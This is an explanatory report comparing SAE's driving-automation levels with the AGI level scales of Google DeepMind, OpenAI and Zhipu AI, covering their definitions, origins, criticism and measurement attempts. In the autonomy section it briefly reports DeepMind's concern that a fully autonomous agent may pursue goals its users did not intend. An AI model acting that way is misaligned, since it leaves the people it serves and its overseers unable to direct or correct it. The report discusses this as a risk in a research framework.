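# Driving-automation levels as a template for AGI roadmaps: Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Zhipu AI

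## What the SAE levels of driving automation measure

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI have each numbered the stages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Carmakers number the stages of self-driving in a similar way, and DeepMind acknowledges in print that it drew on the driving scale. SAE International, an association of aerospace and vehicle engineers, publishes that scale in a document numbered J3016. The scale has six levels, from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where a machine can do all of it anywhere a person could reasonably drive.

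An SAE level specifies which parts of the driving the system does and which parts the human does, not how well the system drives. A system can therefore have a high level even if the driving it does is fairly easy.

### The driving task and who performs it

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases the levels on a few definitions. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, which includes steering, braking, accelerating, signalling, planning manoeuvres, and watching the road and responding to events on it. It doesn't include deciding where and when to go. The operational design domain is the conditions in which the manufacturer intends a system to work, such as road types, weather, speeds, times of day and geography. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle designed to operate only on a military base, in daylight,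 at no more than 25 miles per hour. Fallback is what must happen when the automation fails or leaves its domain. Either a human takes over the driving or brings the vehicle to a safe stop, or the system makes the stop by itself.

With those terms in hand, the levels fit into a small table.

| Level and name (2021) | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who handles fallback | Where it works |
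|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Human, when alerted | Limited domain |
| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited domain |
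| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | No design limits |

Level 0 includes cars with advanced equipment such as automatic emergency braking, which steps in for a moment without changing the driver's job. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, as with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front. At Level 2 it controls both at once, but the driver must still watch the road and step in without waiting for a warning.

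At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within its domain, such as traffic jams on a freeway. The person behind the wheel can stop supervising but must be ready to take over when alerted, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone to take over. If it is limited to freeways and the person in the driver's seat is asleep when the freeway ends, it brings the car to a safe stop by itself. That person counts as a passenger while the system is on.

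SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a two-page summary of the original 2014 standard, calls the step from Level 2 to Level 3 a key distinction, since from Level 3 up the system performs the entire driving task. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, gives a simple test for which side of that step a system is on: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

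Levels 4 and 5 divide the work of driving in the same way. The only difference is that a Level 5 system has no design limits on its domain. However, it only has to drive where a "typically skilled human driver" could reasonably take an ordinary car, so it may pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm. This is the only point where the definitions use human ability, and it sets the range of conditions a system must handle. The definitions don't specify how well the system must drive in those conditions.

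### Why a higher level does not mean a better driver

A system at a higher SAE level isn't necessarily harder to build, and SAE's own example is the airport shuttle. Driverless people movers have run on enclosed tracks for decades, and they count as Level 4 because nobody on board has to supervise or take over. A Level 3 system that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is technically much harder to build. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" works on a very wide range of roads but is Level 2 because the driver must supervise it throughout.

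These oddities come from a simplification that SAE International openly describes. J3016 combines who or what does the driving and the conditions in which they do it into a single row of numbers. A "Level 4" system, for example, could be a robotaxi or a parking aid. SAE therefore holds that a proper description of any system from Level 1 to Level 4 has to give its domain along with its level.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reduced the domain in which they operate in November 2026, but its service remained at Level 4 and passengers still had no duty to watch the road. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on November 11, after several of them had entered a construction closure, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Fortune (November 2026), in "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...", reported that as of November 18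 the cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

SAE separates legal limits from technical ones, so a legal ban arguably doesn't change a car's domain, which is a matter of design. For example, a car able to drive on every American road would still be Level 5 if the law stopped it at the Canadian border. But SAE also lets a manufacturer set a domain for reasons of risk management or revenue, which seems to cover Waymo's decision to withdraw from freeways nationwide. The level stays the same whether or not the domain has changed.

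The construction closure does not lower the level either. The manufacturer assigns a level based on what it designed the system to do and what role it leaves to the user, because in SAE's view no test or set of tests could conclusively establish the level. A Level 5 system that meets a road it cannot handle does not automatically drop to Level 4, and a prototype Level 4 system is still Level 4 when a test driver is watching it. SAE rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. It also rules out giving a level to a whole car, since one vehicle can offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. The level at any moment is that of whichever feature is on.

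### Where the scale came from

Numbered scales for dividing work between humans and machines long predate J3016. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed ten levels of automation in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the form usually quoted, the human decides and does everything at the lowest level. At the next levels, the computer offers a set of options, then narrows them down, then suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts while ignoring the human. The scale describes who decides and whose approval is needed, and it applies to almost any task, whereas J3016 is tied to the specific parts of driving.

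J3016 derives directly from a 2013 report by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. SAE's task force largely adopted the report's levels, then added supporting definitions and a sixth level, full automation, at the top. The first edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), gave detailed definitions only for the three highest levels. SAE revised the standard in 2016, 2018 and 2021, writing the last revision jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

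A newer edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, dated September 2026, replaces the short names in the table above with longer descriptors. Level 4, formerly "High Driving Automation", becomes "Automated driving under defined conditions, with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE changed the wording to make the differences between levels clearer, but warns that the descriptors still do not define the levels. The change is understandable because "partial", "conditional", "high" and "full" sound like grades of quality, while the replacements describe who does what. The new edition also carries a note that J3016 is not a safety standard.

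### Whether the levels describe an order of progress

A roadmap needs ordered stages, which SAE International's J3016 does not provide. SAE calls its levels "descriptive and informative, rather than normative". It also describes them as nominal, not ordinal, meaning that the numbers are labels. Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, and it need not use more sophisticated technology or arrive later. The 2014 summary included the same disclaimer, that the levels "imply no particular order of market introduction".

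But SAE International also advertises "a step-wise progression through the levels" in that same summary, its own leaflet, and repeats the phrase in the 2021 edition when listing the changes to the German scheme. This helps explain why readers saw the levels as a ladder. The levels are also more than labels, because they rank systems by how much of the driving task they take on, though not by difficulty, quality or date. From Level 0 to Level 4, the system takes over more of the task at each step and hands none of it back. Level 5 then removes the limits on where the system works.

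The market has not moved through the levels in order either. The airport shuttles reached Level 4 long before any carmaker sold a Level 3 car. Waymo built a Level 4 service for selected cities. Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 system for highway traffic jams, usable up to 40 miles per hour, but removed it from its cars in January 2026 in favour of an upcoming Level 2 system. Buyers may value supervised driving on many roads more than unsupervised driving in a traffic jam, so moving down a level is not necessarily a step backwards.

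### Criticism from within the driving field

The levels have drawn many complaints, and Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) review the standard's evolution, critics and future in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*. The most persistent objection is to Level 3, which allows a person to stop watching the road but relies on that person to take over at short notice. In *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, Fernández Llorca (2021) points out that J3016 does not define the requirements for a safe transition between levels, what should happen when the driver ignores the alert, or what counts as an acceptable minimum of risk. This list draws partly on a critique by Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the ten-level scale, and Toshiyuki Inagaki.

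According to SAE, a Level 3 vehicle may have a backup that stops it in its lane and turns on the hazard lights if the user doesn't respond to an alert to take over. The backup is optional because J3016 imposes no requirements on anyone. A level assigns roles regardless of behaviour, so a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still classified as the person ready to take over. The definition therefore covers who should respond to an alert, but not whether they will.

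Other critics object to the numbered levels themselves, because they suggest steady progress and make more automation look better than less. SAE disclaims both ideas, but the habit of thinking this way is strong. Even Fernández Llorca, who defends the levels, describes Level 3 as a perhaps necessary but undesirable "transitional step towards higher levels of automation".

Critics use the term "autonowashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for marketing that makes a system sound more independent than it is. Matthew Avery of Thatcham Research, a British centre funded by insurers, complained of "misconceptions and misuse" of this kind in Autovista24's *Levels of autonomy refined to prevent misinterpretation*. J3016 seems the wrong target for this criticism, because most of the confusion comes from product names, and SAE discourages the words "autonomous" and "self-driving". A driver who knows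 that "Full Self-Driving" is Level 2, and knows what Level 2 means, is better informed than one who knows only the name, but few car buyers read the 41-page taxonomy.

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, has proposed a classification meant for those buyers. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, sort systems by what the driver's eyes and hands must do:

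- Eyes on, hands on: the person drives and the system helps.
- Eyes on, hands off: the system drives and the person monitors it.
- Eyes off, hands off: the person can stop monitoring.
- No driver: nobody needs to be at the wheel.

Some carmakers have informally adopted the vocabulary. The scheme is easier to remember than SAE's. It also sets a standard of performance, which J3016 deliberately leaves out, and this difference matters for any comparison with AI. To qualify as eyes-off, a system must not make frequent or reproducible errors and must handle typical manoeuvres, such as another car cutting in.

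### What the levels are good for

Defenders of J3016 mostly say it is useful as a shared language. Since at least SAE International's *J3016* (2016), its stated purposes have been to clarify the driver's role, settle questions of scope in laws and standards, give engineers a framework for specifications, and save time. The US Department of Transportation adopted the levels in its policy guidance of September 2016. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, manufacturers determine the level of their own systems under SAE's definitions, and the federal road-safety agency reviews the result and advises them if it disagrees. Legislators can then write separate rules for cars that need a supervising driver and cars that do not. They still have to decide who is liable, because SAE describes its levels as technical, not legal.

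J3016 appeals to engineers because it is stable. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, described keeping it at a "Constitution" level while other groups write more detailed definitions consistent with it, such as those for manoeuvres and testing. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, credits it with first giving the field common technical terms and only later expanding to recognise the human roles in driving automation. Fernández Llorca would emphasise those roles further. In his scheme the human is an assisted driver at Levels 1 and 2, a backup who assists the system at Level 3, and a passenger from Level 4 upwards.

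## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, published a numbered scale for general AI in November 2023. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on how well they perform compared with people and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A second scale rates autonomy, or how much a system does without human direction. The paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024, and the team revised it in September 2025.

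### What the paper takes from SAE

The framework borrows from the driving levels explicitly but only slightly. In early versions of the abstract, including the January 2024 update, the team hoped that the framework would be "useful in an analogous way to the levels of autonomous driving" by giving people a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. The abstract of the 2025 revision doesn't mention driving, but the comparison remains in the body of the paper, under the last of six principles for defining AGI. There Morris and colleagues write that SAE's levels "allowed for clear discussions of policy and progress relating to autonomous vehicles", and argue that levels of AGI would have similar value.

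The Google DeepMind team borrowed SAE's idea of an agreed set of numbered stages, but SAE's working definitions, such as the operational design domain and fallback, have no direct counterpart in the AGI levels. The sixth principle also gives J3016 too much credit, since SAE doesn't offer its levels as a measure of progress and many people have misread them as one.

Morris and colleagues also point to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which came out while they were working on their paper and uses a different template from driving automation. It ranks AI systems by risk, on a scale modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms.

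### The six principles

The team reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI and related ideas, from Alan Turing's imitation game to the economic definition in OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them:

1. Focus on capabilities, not processes. An AGI doesn't have to think like a human or be conscious.
2. Focus on both generality and performance. A chatbot that attempts every kind of task but often gets the answer wrong falls short on performance.
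3. Focus on cognitive and metacognitive tasks. An AGI doesn't need a body, but it must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help.
4. Focus on potential, not deployment. A system that can do the work qualifies even if nobody has put it to use.
5. Focus on ecological validity. Tests should use realistic tasks that people value, even if those are harder to score.
6. Focus on the path to AGI, not a single endpoint.

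The fourth principle has a parallel in J3016, where a legal ban doesn't lower a system's level. The team adopted the principle because legal, ethical and social obstacles can delay the use of a system without making it less capable. They object to defining AGI by economic value partly for the same reason, since a system produces that value only once people use it.

### Performance and generality

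The main scale is a grid with six levels of performance as rows and two kinds of scope as columns, narrow (a clearly defined task or set of tasks) and general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills). The examples below come from the paper.

| Performance level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
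| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, as of 2023 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
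| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" until the 2025 revision, and discussions of the paper still sometimes use the older name. "Skilled" adults are those who have the relevant skill at all, so the comparison group for English writing is every adult who can read and write English, not just professional writers.

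The Level 1 entry for general systems describes the chatbots of 2023 and is now out of date. Even then, Morris and colleagues thought the best language models were already Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding. A general system's level reflects its performance across a wide range of tasks, so it can be well above that level on particular ones.

The labels for general systems at Levels 1 to 4 all include "AGI", which can mislead readers because an "Emerging AGI" isn't an AGI in the usual sense. The team thinks Competent AGI best matches many earlier definitions, including that of Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and co-author of the paper, and that reaching it may bring rapid social change. OpenAI's definition, which involves outperforming people at most paid work, fits Level 4 better.

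The paper's placement of DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, suggests how much these ratings depend on judgement. Morris and colleagues rate it Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, while faults such as hands with the wrong number of fingers keep it from Level 4. But Expert requires reaching the 90th percentile of people who can draw, which is a higher standard than drawing better than most people. They say it may only be Competent in practice, because many users can't write prompts that get the best out of it. They also call all their placements approximations.

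The generality axis is cruder still, with only two values, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to treating generality as all or nothing.

### Autonomy as a separate choice

The second scale describes how people and an AI system share the work. It also has six levels, and the paper suggests what capability would make each arrangement likely to succeed.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Capability that makes it likely |
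|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1, Tool | The human controls the task and automates minor parts of it | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2, Consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when a human asks | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3, Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals and coordinate their goals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
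| 4, Expert | The AI leads, while the human gives guidance or does sub-tasks | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5, Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | An autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

"Agent" has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary usage, where it covers any AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, even under close human supervision.

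Morris and colleagues say that greater capability "unlocks" higher autonomy but doesn't determine it. Designers and users still choose the autonomy level, and they may prefer a low one for a particular task however capable the system is. A general system can unlock a given autonomy level at a lower performance level than a narrow one, because its abilities are uneven and people can use it where it is strongest.

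Even a high-performing system may work well at the top three autonomy levels only if it can also recognize when to ask a human for help. The definition of Level 5 assumes that the AI acts in line with human intentions without constant oversight, yet the paper also lists misalignment, the pursuit of goals its users did not intend, as a risk of that level. A developer therefore can't infer from high test scores alone that full autonomy is safe.

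The paper uses driving as an example. Even when Level 5 self-driving cars are widely available, people may still want a Level 0 car to teach a learner, take a licence test, enjoy driving or cope with weather that the sensors can't handle. Morris and colleagues say a Level 5 self-driving car would probably be a Level 4 or 5 narrow AI on their own performance scale. It would be narrow because driving is a single, clearly defined task, however many roads the car can use.

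That conversion doesn't follow from SAE's definitions, which set no standard for how well a Level 5 system drives. Level 4 on DeepMind's scale means driving at least as well as the 99th percentile of people who can drive. The estimate makes sense if manufacturers wouldn't sell a car without design limits until it drove extremely well, but that is a guess.

The autonomy table is closer to J3016 than the performance grid is, because it deals with who does what. But *Levels of AGI* cites SAE mainly to justify having levels of AGI at all. For autonomy, it compares its approach with earlier scales of computer automation, including Thomas Sheridan's. The team regards those scales as centred on how much control the designer gives up to the computer, and its own as centred on styles of interaction. Both still run from a human doing everything to a machine acting alone.

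### What the paper leaves open

The performance thresholds are precise, but applying them to a general system requires knowing what to test. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count towards generality, what share of them a system must pass, or whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They accept that classifying systems unambiguously will require a standard benchmark, but they don't propose one.

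DeepMind's levels are claims about measured performance, so the lack of a test is a much larger gap than it is in J3016, where an SAE level depends on the manufacturer's design and not on a test.

The team did not propose a benchmark because choosing the tasks is immensely complex and should involve people from many organisations and disciplines. They say a good benchmark would cover a broad range of abilities, from mathematics and spatial reasoning to social intelligence and creativity, and would include open-ended tasks that need human judgement to score. It would also be a "living benchmark", with a procedure for adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do.

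"Levels of AGI" expects the pass mark to be "a very high percentage" of tasks but probably not 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Showing that a system falls short is easier, because testers only have to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. The two rules are awkward to combine. If a system can fail some tasks and still qualify, a few failures can't rule it out unless most people can do those tasks.

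### DeepMind's later work on measurement

DeepMind has since published a testing method and paid for some new tests, but it doesn't appear to have released a benchmark that assigns systems to its levels.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Morris and Legg, introduced a measurement method in March 2026. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

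Evaluators would first give the system a wide set of tasks for each faculty, kept private so that it can't have seen the answers in training. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they would work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty, producing a profile of its strengths and weaknesses.

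This partly answers the open questions. The relevant tasks are those that cover the ten faculties, and a system that scores below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. Burnell and colleagues don't settle how to combine the scores within a faculty. They also want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from a system that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

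The profiles can't be read as levels, however, because the comparison group has changed. The 2023 thresholds are based on adults who have the relevant skill, while the 2026 ones are based on adults with a secondary education, whether or not they have the skill. For example, the new taxonomy includes understanding computer code. Most adults can't program, so a system could easily beat the median of the new group and still be worse than the median programmer.

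The type of task has changed as well. The fifth principle is to use realistic tasks that people value, and the 2023 paper warned that tests borrowed from psychology might not be valid for machines. The new method uses tasks that isolate one faculty at a time. Burnell and colleagues accept that these can't replace trials on real work, and that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to practical performance.

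The paper profiles hypothetical systems. The researchers considered existing benchmarks insufficient, partly because many good ones are public and models may have trained on them, and were working with academics on private replacements. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a $200,000 competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, to fill the five largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed in April. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by the entrant zxsimon, describes winning the executive-functions prize with a partner. The contest produced some tests, but the winning entries aren't yet a full battery with human baselines.

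*We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) introduced a newer DeepMind test of 544 prompts on 24 November. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), the test checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. Reliability matters for the levels because the 2023 paper criticised language models for lacking it. But questions that nearly any adult can answer are unlikely to distinguish a model at the 50th percentile of skilled adults from one at the 90th.

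The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists DeepMind's levels among many proposals and finds that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

### The June 2026 assessment

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, June 2026) scored several definitions of AGI, including DeepMind's, on whether they could settle a public dispute about a particular system. Another was *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which does specify its tests. They are adapted from human psychological tests in ten areas and compare AI with a well-educated adult. Of two older models, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

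| Criterion | DeepMind's levels | *A Definition of AGI* |
|---|---|---|
| Can competent people turn it into a test and agree on the result? | Partial | High |
| Does it require breadth across different domains? | High | High |
| Is it explicit about whether AGI must be autonomous? | High | Partial |
| Does it specify the standard or group for comparison? | Partial | High |
| Will the same rule mean the same thing over time? | Partial | Partial |

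DeepMind's levels score well on breadth and autonomy because the paper treats each as a separate dimension. They score only "partial" on testing because the paper describes what a benchmark should be like but does not supply one. No definition in the assessment got the top score on every criterion.

Aguilera Briones also audited who controls each definition, but did not score this. DeepMind wrote the levels, and choosing benchmarks, certifying results and revising the levels all remain tied to it. He treats this as a fact about governance, not as evidence that DeepMind assigned any system to a level for strategic reasons.

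Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, and he says that independent raters still need to test the method. His reason for marking the levels down on comparison is open to question. He says the mapping from percentiles to levels needs more detail, but that mapping is among the clearest parts of the DeepMind paper. The paper is vaguer about who counts as skilled at each task.

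The low mark for testing is harder to dismiss, because Morris and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to help policymakers and regulators set clear criteria, and regulators can't enforce a threshold without a way to measure it. A common language was also one of the team's main aims, and Aguilera Briones concedes that a definition meant only to provide shared vocabulary could be vaguer than one meant to settle disputes.

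DeepMind had good reasons in 2023 to wait before choosing the tasks. Choosing them alone would have given it a clearer test but also more control over how people graded its products. Those reasons have since weakened, because leaving the question open didn't by itself bring in other organisations. DeepMind staff wrote the 2026 taxonomy, although outside academics and contest entrants are helping to build the tests.

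A living benchmark would also make the levels less stable. Aguilera Briones rates ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests designed by the researcher François Chollet, only "partial" for stability because its second version was harder and made earlier scores difficult to compare. DeepMind's benchmark would have the same problem whenever testers added tasks. A system that passed as Competent one year could fail the next without having changed, so testers would need to report the test version with each rating.

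## OpenAI's five levels and Zhipu AI's roadmap

OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale of progress towards AGI in July 2024, eight months after DeepMind published its levels. Zhipu AI presented a five-level roadmap that December and has since replaced most of it. Both scales are lists of short descriptions, without DeepMind's separate ratings for performance, generality and autonomy.

### OpenAI's scale

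According to PYMNTS, OpenAI presented the levels at a staff meeting on 9 July, and Bloomberg reported them two days later. The descriptions below come from Bloomberg's article, which TechCentral republished, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024). The Axios article lists the definitions from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg had reproduced.

1. Chatbots can converse in ordinary language.
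2. Reasoners can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no access to tools.
3. Agents can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators can come up with new innovations or, in the reproduced document, "aid in invention".
5. Organisations can do the work of an organisation.

Executives said at the meeting that OpenAI was at Level 1 but close to Level 2. They also demonstrated a research project using GPT-4 that, in OpenAI's view, showed some human-like reasoning. That September, chief executive Sam Altman said at a T-Mobile investor event that o1, a new model that reasons at length before it answers, had reached Level 2, and that Level 3 would follow fairly quickly.

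OpenAI's senior leaders wrote the levels and said they might change. They planned to ask employees, investors and the board for comments.

The published descriptions came without tests or pass marks. The doctorate at Level 2 is the closest to a threshold, but it leaves open which problems count and how many a system must solve. Level 3 specifies how long a system works, not how much it gets done, and a slow system could take days over a job that a fast one finishes in an hour. Level 4 depends heavily on whether the wording requires a system to invent something itself or only to help someone else do so, which is much easier. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, arguably helps already, although it can't hold a conversation. Without clearer criteria, outsiders would struggle to dispute a claim by OpenAI to have reached a particular level.

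The scale also doesn't specify the level at which AGI begins, as Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. This omission is odd for a company whose founding mission is to make sure that AGI benefits humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming people at most paid work, but a system could plausibly meet that definition at Level 3, if it were good enough at enough jobs, or only at Level 5.

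*Misnaming and other issues*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related objection. Bloomberg had reported the levels as benchmarks for "human-level" AI, but the post argues that the higher ones describe superintelligence. This seems right for only some readings of Level 5. No individual can do all the work of a large company, but its ordinary employees do it together, so many copies of a system with ordinary abilities might manage it too. DeepMind would not call that superintelligence, because its top level requires a system to outperform all humans.

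### Zhipu's roadmap in December 2024

Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering Laboratory in 2019 (Liu, 2024, *Zhipu delivers the latest results of AI Agent*). Its chief executive is Zhang Peng, and its founder and chief scientist is Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua. The company calls its main models GLM, for General Language Model, and now uses the English name Z.AI.

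Zhang Fan, Zhipu AI's chief operating officer, presented the roadmap at a conference run by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The edited transcript (QbitAI, 2024) lists his five levels and the technology he associated with most of them.

Level 1 is language. Zhang Fan thought Zhipu was already very good at this and that models could more or less pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can be mistaken for a human in conversation. He didn't name a product for this level.

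At Level 2, a model solves complex problems by breaking them into parts before answering. His example was OpenAI's o1. He described the change to this level as going from "System 1" to "System 2", psychologists' terms for quick intuition and slow, deliberate thought.

Level 3 is using tools. Zhang Fan began with function calling, in which a model turns a user's request into a structured query to outside software and uses the result in its answer. He then cited Zhipu's own agent, which can also operate the screens of phones, computers and cars as a person would. Zhipu had announced an upgrade to its AutoGLM agent on 29 November, along with GLM-PC, an agent for desktop computers. AutoGLM could carry out tasks of more than 50 steps across several apps, but Liu reported that Zhang Peng admitted models were still some way from replacing human office work.

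Level 4 is self-learning, which Zhipu was trying to achieve with two projects Tang had described that May, GLM-zero and GLM-OS. In GLM-zero, the model would learn by writing its own instructions, then reflecting on and criticising its work. GLM-OS would be a general computing system built around a language model, with memory and a cycle of planning, acting and checking.

Level 5 is AI that surpasses humans. Zhang Fan said the level had no very clear definition yet, but that the direction was towards AI that could investigate ultimate questions such as the laws of science and the origin of the world.

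### Why Zhang Fan put self-learning fourth

Zhang Fan asked the audience to treat human intelligence as a fixed line and machine intelligence as a curve rising towards it. People raise the curve by labelling data, supplying the answers or judgements that a model learns from. Once the curve reaches the line, he asked, how are people supposed to label the data, and where will the model get more knowledge? If people have nothing left to teach it, the model has to learn from its own activity, so self-learning is the step before surpassing humans.

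This works best for labels that people write from their own knowledge. But people can often check an answer they couldn't have found, such as a completed sudoku, and a computer can run a program to see whether it works. A model may also be better than any teacher in one subject and worse than a novice in another, so human labels are likely to stop helping at different times in different fields. The model may need self-learning in some fields long before it reaches human level in others.

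### Where the 2024 roadmap came from

Zhang Fan introduced Zhipu's levels by saying that OpenAI had published a grading of AGI capabilities and that Zhipu had its own understanding of it. Zhipu's first three levels closely follow OpenAI's chatbots, reasoners and agents. OpenAI's fourth level is about invention and its fifth is about doing the work of an organisation, whereas Zhipu's top two are about how a system learns and whether it surpasses people.

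Those two levels appear to come from Tang. *GLM*, his 2024 Chinese slides, includes a forecast that he dated to 2023, before OpenAI's scale existed. He predicted that within 5 to 20 years AI would use self-learning to advance from GPT to "GPT-zero", surpass humans in every area and perhaps investigate the laws of science and the origin of the world. Zhang Fan's Levels 4 and 5 use nearly the same words. The 2023 date is Tang's own label on a later slide, but his self-learning project was certainly public before OpenAI's levels were.

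Tang presented that project at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, on 9 May 2024. Tang, in *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, also showed a different series of stages, without numbers:

- a chatbot that works in text
- a chatbot that also handles other media, such as images
- a virtual assistant that operates software
- a real-world assistant, such as a robot
- AGI, followed by a question mark

These stages run from "passively invoked" to "proactive", and they include robots, which Zhang Fan's levels leave out. Zhipu therefore already had a sequence and much of the content when OpenAI's scale appeared. It seems to have adopted OpenAI's five-level format and its emphasis on reasoning as a separate second stage.

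### How the roadmap changed

Zhipu's leaders became more cautious about the highest levels of the scale and more specific about the middle ones. In September 2025 Zhang Peng expressed doubts about setting a date for superintelligence, which Tang's slide had placed 5 to 20 years away.

By spring 2026 the company had a different set of phases. Notes from Dolphin Research, which covers companies for investors, describe Phase IV as "long-horizon tasks", workflows that last days or weeks and require a model to manage both working and long-term memory. Phase V was an "autonomous OS", in which a language model would act as the operating system and identify the services a user's request needed. Self-learning and surpassing humans were no longer the top two stages.

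They were still among the company's aims. In July 2026 Tang sent staff a letter announcing the "Touch High Plan", which put AGI research ahead of short-term commercial returns. He wrote that "anything short of the summit is failure". According to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*, the letter listed four priorities: long-horizon tasks, autonomous agent systems, fully self-training models, and security controls that keep pace with the models' abilities. The company would pursue these together, so work on self-learning no longer depended on completing an earlier stage.

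The company published another set of levels on 31 August in Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), a filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange. The levels are chat, coding, agent, co-work and autonomous AI. Management also gave a threshold a model must cross to reach each level after the first.

| Level | OpenAI, July 2024 | Zhipu, December 2024 | Zhipu, August 2026 | Threshold for the 2026 rung |
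|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots: conversation | Language | Chat: a single response | None given |
| 2 | Reasoners: problem-solving at doctoral level | Solving complex problems | Coding: code that runs | Results that someone can verify |
| 3 | Agents: several days of action for a user | Using tools | Agent: a completed chain of steps | Long-term planning and recovery from errors |
| 4 | Innovators: new inventions, or help with them | Self-learning | Co-work: work that a professional can review | Reliable enough that professionals would rather review the work than redo it |
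| 5 | Organisations: the work of an organisation | Surpassing humans | Autonomous AI: long-term goals without human supervision | Ability to judge whether its own outputs are correct |

Coding is much narrower than solving complex problems, but it is easier to measure. Management chose it as the starting point because clear goals and automatic tests give a model definite feedback to learn from. The company expected the skills to transfer to other fields, and says its work in cybersecurity has confirmed this.

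Zhipu's third level has the same name as OpenAI's but a lower threshold. At OpenAI's Level 3, agents work for several days. Zhipu's management described the current frontier as engineering tasks lasting hours, with complete projects lasting days as the next step. A model could therefore qualify as an agent on Zhipu's scale without reaching OpenAI's Level 3.

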